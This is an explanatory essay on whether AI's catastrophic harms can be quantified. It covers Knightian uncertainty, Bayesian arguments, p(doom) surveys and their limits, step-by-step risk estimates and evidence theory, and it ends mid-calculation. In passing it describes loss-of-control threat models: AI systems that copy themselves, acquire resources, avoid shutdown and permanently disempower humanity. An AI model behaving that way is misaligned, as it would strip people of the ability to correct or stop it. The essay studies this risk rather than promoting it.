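# Whether the harms of AI can be calculated, and what follows for speeding up or slowing down its development

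## What it means for a harm to be calculable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work otherwise requiring human thought, such as writing software, reading medical scans or planning experiments. In 2026 companies, governments and researchers disagree about how fast the most capable of these systems, called frontier AI, should advance. Some want development to continue at full speed, some want a pause, and others favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily stopping. Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how bad it would be.

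Many people doubt that anybody can answer those questions with numbers. Their doubt is the starting point of an argument in three steps:

1. Nobody can calculate the worst harms of AI.
2. Where nobody can calculate the harms, the right policy is caution. (Some people draw the opposite lesson: harms that nobody can calculate are no reason to give up benefits that everybody can see.)
3. Competition leaves no choice anyway, because a rival company or country will build the technology whatever the cautious ones do.

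If rivals really leave no choice about how fast to develop AI, it hardly matters whether ignorance favours caution or boldness. But it also matters what people mean by "calculate". When they say the harms cannot be calculated, they may mean only that experts cannot agree on an exact probability, or they may be making the much larger claim that nobody can even list the possible disasters. A policy that suits the modest claim may be foolish if the larger one is true.

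### Probability times magnitude

In technical use, risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it is. The European Union's AI Act defines it this way, as Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati note in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024). The usual method is to multiply the two, so a 2% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $1 million. A full assessment adds up these products over every possible outcome.

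Insurers have a version of this for harms that recur. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI, borrow the simplest one. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of harmful events up to that time and each Z is the loss from one event. If events arrive at an average rate of r per year and cost m on average, the expected loss over t years is r × t × m. Anyone who wants to use the formula needs a rate, a description of what the events are and what they cost, and a unit in which to add the costs together. Each of these can be missing.

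The oldest worry about calculating a harm is that no one knows how often it will occur. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight observed that a business which knows every possible outcome and its probability can treat its losses, over many ventures, as a fixed cost like rent. Knight reserved the word "risk" for measurable cases like this. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to be grouped with similar ones, so that no one can say how often each outcome occurs.

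The English economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some probabilities have no numerical value. A walker caught in a thunderstorm is less likely to get home alive than he was before it broke, but not by any definite amount. Keynes thought that some probabilities can't even be compared. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, it may be wrong to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not, and the walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) later distinguished degrees of uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, the weather is moderately uncertain, and for a European war or the price of copper in twenty years there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

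In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He points out that a regulator who knows a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% is practically dealing with risk, while one who knows only that it lies between 1% and 99% knows almost nothing. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and he calls them "bounded uncertainty."

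A worse difficulty arises when the list of outcomes is incomplete. Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, point out that people often do not even know what kinds of things might happen. Their term "radical uncertainty" also covers vagueness and ill-defined problems, but Carpenter and colleagues apply it to AI in the narrower sense of an incomplete list. They contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage is, how doctors detect it and what it costs, and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, they argue, many of the harms have not happened yet and nobody has thought of them. An analyst can always add a line for "something else" and give it a probability, but she cannot say how large a loss to multiply that probability by. Zanotti and colleagues trace part of the problem to the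 generality of the systems, since if nobody can foresee all the uses of a model, nobody can say who a failure would hurt or how badly.

The calculation can also fail when people don't know how to value the losses. To add losses up, they need to know roughly how much worse one is than another, not just which is worse. Sunstein gives the example of a catastrophic pandemic and the enormous spending needed to control it, which may be hard to place on one scale. Better forecasting doesn't solve this problem, because two officials could agree on every probability and consequence and still disagree about the total.

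### What incalculable does not mean

A very large harm can be calculable. For example, a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth is an expected loss of 8,000 lives a year. Kay and King likewise use "long tails" to mean rare but well-defined events, such as a long losing streak at roulette, and exclude them from radical uncertainty.

Treating a harm as infinite creates a different problem. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so a policy with a 10% chance of extinction comes out exactly as bad as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. This happens even if both probabilities are known exactly, because the problem comes from the infinite value placed on extinction. Any finite value, however large, avoids it.

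Other harms are ones that nobody has measured yet. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes argues that a probability is always relative to some body of evidence. A probability can be unknown to people because they have failed to work out what their present evidence supports. But when new evidence makes a number possible, they have a new probability and have not discovered the old one. So "not yet measured" fits last year's losses from online fraud, which a decent survey could establish. Applying the phrase to human extinction by AI assumes that the evidence needed for a number will one day turn up, and that assumption needs an argument.

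The source of the uncertainty also matters. Sunstein imagines an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. A player who draws blue wins $1,000 and a player who draws green pays $1,000. Uncertainty about the proportions is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge, and counting the balls would end it. Suppose someone counts and finds 100 blue ones. The chance of winning is now 40% and the expected result is a loss of $200, but the player still does not know which ball she will draw. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the draw, and further study of the urn will not reduce it. Most of what people do not know about catastrophic AI is epistemic. Whether a given training method keeps a system obedient once it becomes more capable than its trainers is a fact about that method, and research might settle it. This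 is why some people hope to learn more by waiting, though Sunstein warns that waiting has downsides that the same ignorance makes hard to estimate.

### Four harms compared

"The harms of AI" covers things that have little in common, and the calculation fails in different places for different ones.

Insurers can largely calculate the losses from AI-assisted cybercrime, since attacks happen constantly, the victims lose money, and the insurance model above is already used for this kind of loss. The rate of attacks is the hardest part to estimate. Zanotti and colleagues note that anyone can foresee users tricking a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is unclear how to put a probability on this before the model is in wide use. As claims come in afterwards, the uncertainty gradually becomes risk, at least until a new model makes the figures unreliable. The formula also treats losses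 as independent, which is a poor assumption if thousands of attackers use the same tool in the same week.

The expected harm from a pandemic that someone starts with AI help is harder to calculate. Past pandemics give some idea of how many people one could kill and how much money it could cost, although a designed pathogen might behave like nothing on record. The probability is much harder to estimate. Kay and King say of COVID-19 that people knew pandemics were likely but did not know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. A deliberate release also depends on the intentions and competence of a few people who hide both. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams played malign groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. This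 finding is limited to those teams and the models they had, so it does not provide a yearly rate of attacks and is little guide to the effect of later models.

Loss of human control over AI means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The probability of this harm, its possible outcomes and their value are all hard to establish. A permanent loss would happen only once, so there is no group of instances to count, which is Knight's reason for calling a case uncertain. Engineers can count lesser failures, in which a system oversteps its instructions and somebody shuts it down, but no accepted model connects the frequency of those failures to the chance of an irreversible one. The list of outcomes is incomplete, since "loss of control" covers everything from extinction to a world in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. People also disagree about how to value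 human extinction, particularly about whether to count the generations who would never be born.

The slow loss of human decision-making power differs from the other harms because it has no distinct event to count. Without any system breaking loose, people and institutions hand over one decision after another, about hiring, lending, policing or war, because the machine decides faster or better, until human choices have little influence. A person could be quite confident that this will happen, but the insurance formula starts from a count of occurrences, and nobody can name the day on which a society stopped governing itself. The loss also has no obvious unit. If the handover makes people richer and healthier, someone has to judge how much self-government is worth in money or years of life, because no amount of data can determine it.

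The claim that nobody can calculate the harms of AI is mostly false for cybercrime and close to true for losing control of AI. Any argument for caution or boldness that treats these harms alike will be wrong about some of them.

### Can anyone refuse to give a number?

Bayesians have long denied that Knight's distinction marks a real difference. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which she revises as evidence comes in. The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922), reviewing Keynes's treatise, thought Keynes had exaggerated the case for probabilities without numbers, partly by supposing that a probability links any two propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Ramsey later proposed measuring belief with bets. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar theory, and the statistician Leonard Savage built a general account of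 rational choice on it.

One way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the most she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. If that is 20 cents, her probability is 20%. If she would also pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen, she would spend $1.10 on a pair of tickets that returns exactly $1, a certain loss of 10 cents. To avoid such losses, her betting rates must obey the laws of probability. Ordinary decisions can also imply probabilities. If a government simply weighs expected costs and refuses to spend $10 billion on a measure sure to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it acts as though the disaster had a probability below 1%. On this view, everyone who votes to continue, pace or pause AI development already has a probability of catastrophe, whether or not they state it.

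Knight accepted part of the Bayesian view. He wrote that in a single case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because a person turns her opinion into something like odds and acts on those. He doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, but he made one exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A gamble with human survival is surely a decision of that kind.

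The betting method works poorly for the worst outcomes. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, notes that betting rates can reflect how much a person values money in different circumstances as well as what she believes. Most authors since Savage, he notes, have tried to separate the two. Extinction is an extreme example. A ticket that pays out when everyone is dead is worthless to any buyer, so its price is zero however likely she thinks extinction is. She could instead take money now and promise to repay it with interest if the world survives, but then the terms depend on interest rates and trust as well as on belief. It is also hard to infer probabilities from policy choices. The government's choice in the example reveals a probability only because the disaster has a price of $1 trillion. Without an agreed price, its refusal to pay is consistent with almost any probability.

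Sunstein defends Knight differently. He grants that choices imply probabilities, but argues that making choices doesn't require knowing the odds. His two Labradors make decisions about cars and strangers every day, and it does not follow that they know the odds. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist could produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein then asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20% or 60%. There are no frequencies to consult, and he cannot see on what basis a Bayesian would choose.

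De Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist for anything, including roulette wheels, so he would not have been much troubled by the objection that the number for AI lacks an objective basis. Even on his view, though, the two cases differ. People who start with different beliefs about a roulette wheel will come to agree after watching enough spins, but there is no comparable run of trials for the loss of human control. One person may hold a probability of 1% and another 60% without either breaking the rules of probability. I think the Bayesians are right about a private gambler, who needs only her own number. But a government that slows or speeds up an industry should give other people a reason to accept its number, and the betting argument does not provide one.

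Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare", and that regulators can usually defend at least a range, such as above 1% and below 5%. Sometimes a range is enough. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having whatever the probabilities inside that range. But if a technology's possible costs and benefits both run from nothing to $900 billion or more, with extinction among the costs, the range alone can't show whether the technology is worth having. For the gravest harms of AI, a great deal therefore depends on whether experts' current probabilities, often called p(doom), narrow the range or only record how widely the experts differ.

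## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the case against relying on them

People who state a p(doom) are often answering different questions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this accurately in the body, but its summary referred to extinction "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low" (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*), so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability (International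 Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

Researchers who run surveys avoid some of this confusion by giving everyone the same event and, usually, the same deadline. The main results are these:

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Late 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
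| AI experts in the same tournament | Late 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| "Skeptics" in a follow-up study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.1% |
| "Concerned" participants in that study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 25% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | 10% |
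| AI experts, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

### Who gave these numbers, and how

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the 2022 tournament. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade each other. The organisers paid for successful persuasion, but few people changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential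 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they stress how little agreement it produced.

For its follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute recruited 22 people, some skeptical of AI risk and others concerned about it. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all specialists. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe began at 0.1% and the concerned group's at 25%, a 250-fold gap. After weeks of discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the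 answer to close the gap by about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Part of the 250-fold gap is therefore a disagreement about how soon such harm would occur.

The research project AI Impacts surveyed far more people but could not have them debate each other. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and it released the results in September 2026. About 10% replied, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe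 was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported the previous round, gave a median of 5% from 2,778 respondents.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the people who reply to such a survey may differ from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that critics underrate the method because they misunderstand it. But a low response rate can skew the results a lot. About 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, only about a third of everyone invited held it. The survey could also undercount researchers with that view, since the organisers think that researchers at the frontier companies, which now publish less, are probably under-represented.

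The newest large set of estimates is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute gave a panel of experts two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. They put the probability of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 62%.

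The fivefold difference between the two worlds is not necessarily the benefit of slowing down. Progress could be slow because the technology proves difficult, or because governments hold back companies that already know how to go faster. Those situations might carry very different risks, but the panel gave one number for both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, makes a related criticism of forecasts in general. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance does not tell her whether a particular policy would change that chance.

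### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe, because a probability stated without justification gives the people restricted by a policy no reason to accept the policy. They don't object to such forecasting as research, or to companies using the forecasts privately. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would change their plans before seeing the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same should hold when somebody proposes to ban open releases of AI models because of a 10% chance of extinction. They examine the ways a forecaster could justify such a number and conclude that each one fails.

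Most estimates of risk start from a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar to the one in question. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters have suggested several classes for extinction by AI, including animal species that died out, upheavals like the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree and that forecasters can do well on some events that look unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the collective probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters could draw on many past invasions of neighbouring countries, whereas there is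 no past case of a species building its successor.

Even a large reference class may not help in estimating the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take the number seriously, because the data cover attacks across about three orders of magnitude in size and the calculation extends them by another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

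A forecaster can do without similar cases if she has a good theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory or data for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. But even if they are right, it does not follow that anyone would lose control of such an AI.

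The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters wrote during the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. A number based on such reasoning can look more scientific than it is. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made a similar objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

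The way a question is asked also affects the answers. titotal describes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction by AI before 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median was 2%. The institute then gave them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller, so at least one of the two answers must be very wrong. The respondents were not experts, but experts presumably also find it easier to write 1% than 0.00001%.

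Some forecasters may give high numbers out of modesty. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance to a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, because going lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Selection may also raise estimates, since people who think AI could end the world are more likely to make a career of studying it. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their knowledge may have led them to that estimate, or they may have attended because they already thought the risk was high. Other biases lower estimates, such as the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor set those aside, arguing that people who want restrictions carry the burden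 of proof.

### Why a good track record does not settle the matter

If nobody can justify the numbers directly, a good record of past predictions is still a weak reason for a government to trust someone's estimate for a catastrophe that has not happened and can happen only once. Such records are more useful for judging weather forecasters, who make a prediction every day.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 and another gives 2%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the first will have given a 99.9% probability to what happened and the second 98%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the first by only 50.5% to 49.5%, after a wait of seven decades that most adults alive today would not survive. If extinction does occur, the second forecaster will have done better, but nobody will be alive to use that evidence.

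Testers could compare the two forecasters on other rare events. If the second gave 2% to each of 150 unrelated events and none of them happened, she would probably be overestimating, because if each event really had a 2% chance, none would happen only about one time in twenty. There are plenty of rare events to ask about, so the test might take only a few years. But the forecaster who is better at judging unlikely bankruptcies or coups may not be the one who better understands what happens when machines become more capable than people.

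Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she can overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. It would therefore take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of grading predictions, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

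The conclusion that nobody could detect this kind of overestimation goes too far. A tester could ignore the overall score and look only at the questions on which the cautious forecaster said 1%. After a few thousand of those, it would be fairly clear that the events were happening about half as often as she predicted. The reference class problem is more serious, because no number of correct forecasts about ordinary events shows that somebody is good at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

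The logarithmic rule also penalizes errors unequally. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure to report the top of their range. They specify in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5% should therefore report 1.7%. This is far above the middle estimate, but it is also the right number for calculating expected harm.

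### Multiplying many uncertain steps

Some forecasters divide the path to catastrophe into steps to try to make their reasoning easier to check. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps, including whether people will have strong incentives to build powerful, goal-directed AI, whether such systems will be hard to make safe, and whether systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. He estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it, multiplied them, and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this estimate to about 10%.

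A 2022 calculation shows that the result depends heavily on how one handles disagreement about the steps. It used probabilities that 42 people who follow the subject gave for a similar list. Multiplying one typical value for each step gives about 19%. The calculation instead multiplied six answers, each from a respondent chosen at random for that step, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

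The results were mostly low because high and low answers don't cancel out when people multiply probabilities. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one step is changed to 10% and another to 100%, the result drops to 1.3%. One very doubtful step can make the whole path unlikely, but even a certain step can't raise the result above the product of the other five.

The method assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to her answer to the next. If an optimist gives 20% to every step and a pessimist gives 95%, their totals are close to zero and 74%, which average about 37%. Picking one of their answers at random for each step lowers the average to 3.6%, because most of the resulting combinations mix the two people's answers, producing views that neither holds. In the actual survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the headline estimate from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary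 mean from 9.6% to about 17%.

titotal gives an example from politics. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he saw six stages ahead and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and Silver later admitted that his estimate had been far too low. The stages were probably not independent, since whatever carried a candidate through the early ones was likely to help him in the later ones. The same may be true of AI. If it turns out to be much more powerful than people expect, companies will be keener to use it and people will find it harder to stop.

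The 1.6% also depends on an unusual average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates a lot of weight. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 10%, and a government weighing expected harm should use that figure, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. There are reasons to prefer the geometric mean when combining the opinions of several forecasters who have seen the same evidence, but it is the wrong average for someone who thinks the true risk could be either of two very different numbers. The calculation still gives good reason to think that the risk may well be far below the average, and that finding out which steps are doubtful is more useful than arguing about the total.

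### What happens without the numbers

Defenders of forecasting make the Bayesian point that a policy implies a probability even if nobody states one. They would rather have the number written down so that others can criticize it. This is a good argument for stating a number, but it gives little reason to believe the number. Rowe and Beard, two philosophers who study existential risk, warn in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018) that a mistaken or overconfident estimate can lead to a worse outcome than no estimate.

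Estimates expressed in words rather than numbers are also hard to interpret. The safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A reader could take this to mean 1% or 30%. In a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, which Playtech described in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Two people who chose the same answer might have had probabilities in mind that differed by a factor of a hundred.

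Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers are no better than words at conveying how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, because people interpret them so differently. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the number were about a thousand times smaller. But the example also supports using numbers, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how much her view differed from theirs.

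Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also do some good if it is high. I think the reader is right. If every estimate is unreliable, so is an estimate of 0.01%, and the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely needs its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates does not provide that evidence, and they promise to argue for the claim in a later essay.

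For now, those who would restrict AI bear the burden of proof. Placing it on them is a political choice, because uncertainty about the danger does not show which group should have to prove its case. One argument for this choice is that the losses from a ban are certain and fall on identifiable people. But everyone else bears the risk if development goes ahead, and they could also demand a justification that they can reasonably accept.

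Rowe and Beard discuss an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They worry that officials will ignore such a wide range because it makes the subject look like guesswork. They think a high upper limit is a reason to give the risk more attention, particularly compared with dangers known to be small. They also point out that people can sometimes agree on a limit, or on which of two risks is greater, without agreeing on a probability. Using the AI estimates to bound or compare risks is more modest than entering 10% into a cost-benefit analysis. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war they think unlikely.

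### Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Forecasters have also predicted how quickly AI would improve, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The 2022 tournament included questions about four tests of AI, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

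AI researchers have also been predicting earlier dates. According to Portfolio, in 2016 the AI Impacts respondents gave 2061 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Repeated changes in one direction suggest that the earlier predictions were too late, though nobody can yet say whether 2042 is right. The respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They gave 2098 as the date for an even chance that machines could do every occupation, 56 years after the date for every task, and the organisers could not fully explain the difference.

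These results are a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but they are much weaker evidence that the experts are right about extinction. The only four tests measured related abilities, so they are closer to one success than to four. Sarma and colleagues say that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check whether anyone's probabilities are reliable. More forecasts will resolve soon. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. But accurate forecasts of cybercrime losses would not show that a forecaster can judge whether humans can control a system more capable than themselves.

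Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving extremely powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and extinction a 1.9% chance if it does. If the recent results persuaded her that powerful AI was certain to arrive, her estimate of extinction would rise to 1.9%, still less than a tenth of the concerned group's estimate. The rest of the disagreement is about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it, and mathematics test scores provide almost no evidence about either.

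## Ways to measure a risk without a single probability

A forecaster who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% may have strong evidence that it will not happen, or she may have almost no evidence and be guessing low. Readers cannot tell which from the number alone. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to record how much people know as well as what they expect. Others still use probabilities but estimate them for detailed scenarios, or for the separate steps of an attack, where there may be more evidence.

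### Belief and Plausibility

The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed evidence theory in the 1960s and 1970s. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory to AI. It starts with the example of someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

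She can be sure of a star on only one of the six faces, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which evidence theory calls the Belief in a star. Two faces definitely have no star, but the other four could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If she has to state a probability, she might assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones and answer 1/3.

Lohn writes the same information as a triplet, [C, N, I]. For AI, C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the other quantities follow:

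- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I, which is the same as 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

If there is no ignorance, all three are equal.

Ordinary probability has no separate measure of ignorance. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the jury has a Belief of 80% in his guilt. The other 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless. Worthless testimony is not evidence of innocence, so the jury's Belief in his innocence is zero.

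Lohn uses triplets to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the skeptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 study. The two groups could have had exactly the same Belief in a catastrophe:

| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

With these triplets, both groups would find the case for catastrophe equally weak. They would disagree about how strong the case against it is, so debating ways AI might kill everyone would waste their time.

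Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants how strong they thought the evidence was. Their comments suggest that their Beliefs differed. The concerned group was impressed by cases of more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The example also depends heavily on Lohn's formula for probability, which leaves ignorance out. Another convention splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 5/12 instead of 1/3 for the die. The skeptics' triplet then gives 25% and the concerned group's gives 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from 250-fold to twofold. It is also hard to imagine someone who admits to 99.8% ignorance settling on the 25% that Lohn's formula gives, just because the remaining 0.2% divides one to three.

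### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining what several experts say. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining weights of 0.85 and 0.8 are pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the combined evidence fails only if both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined Belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, higher than either expert's.

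If they are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts contradict each other. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

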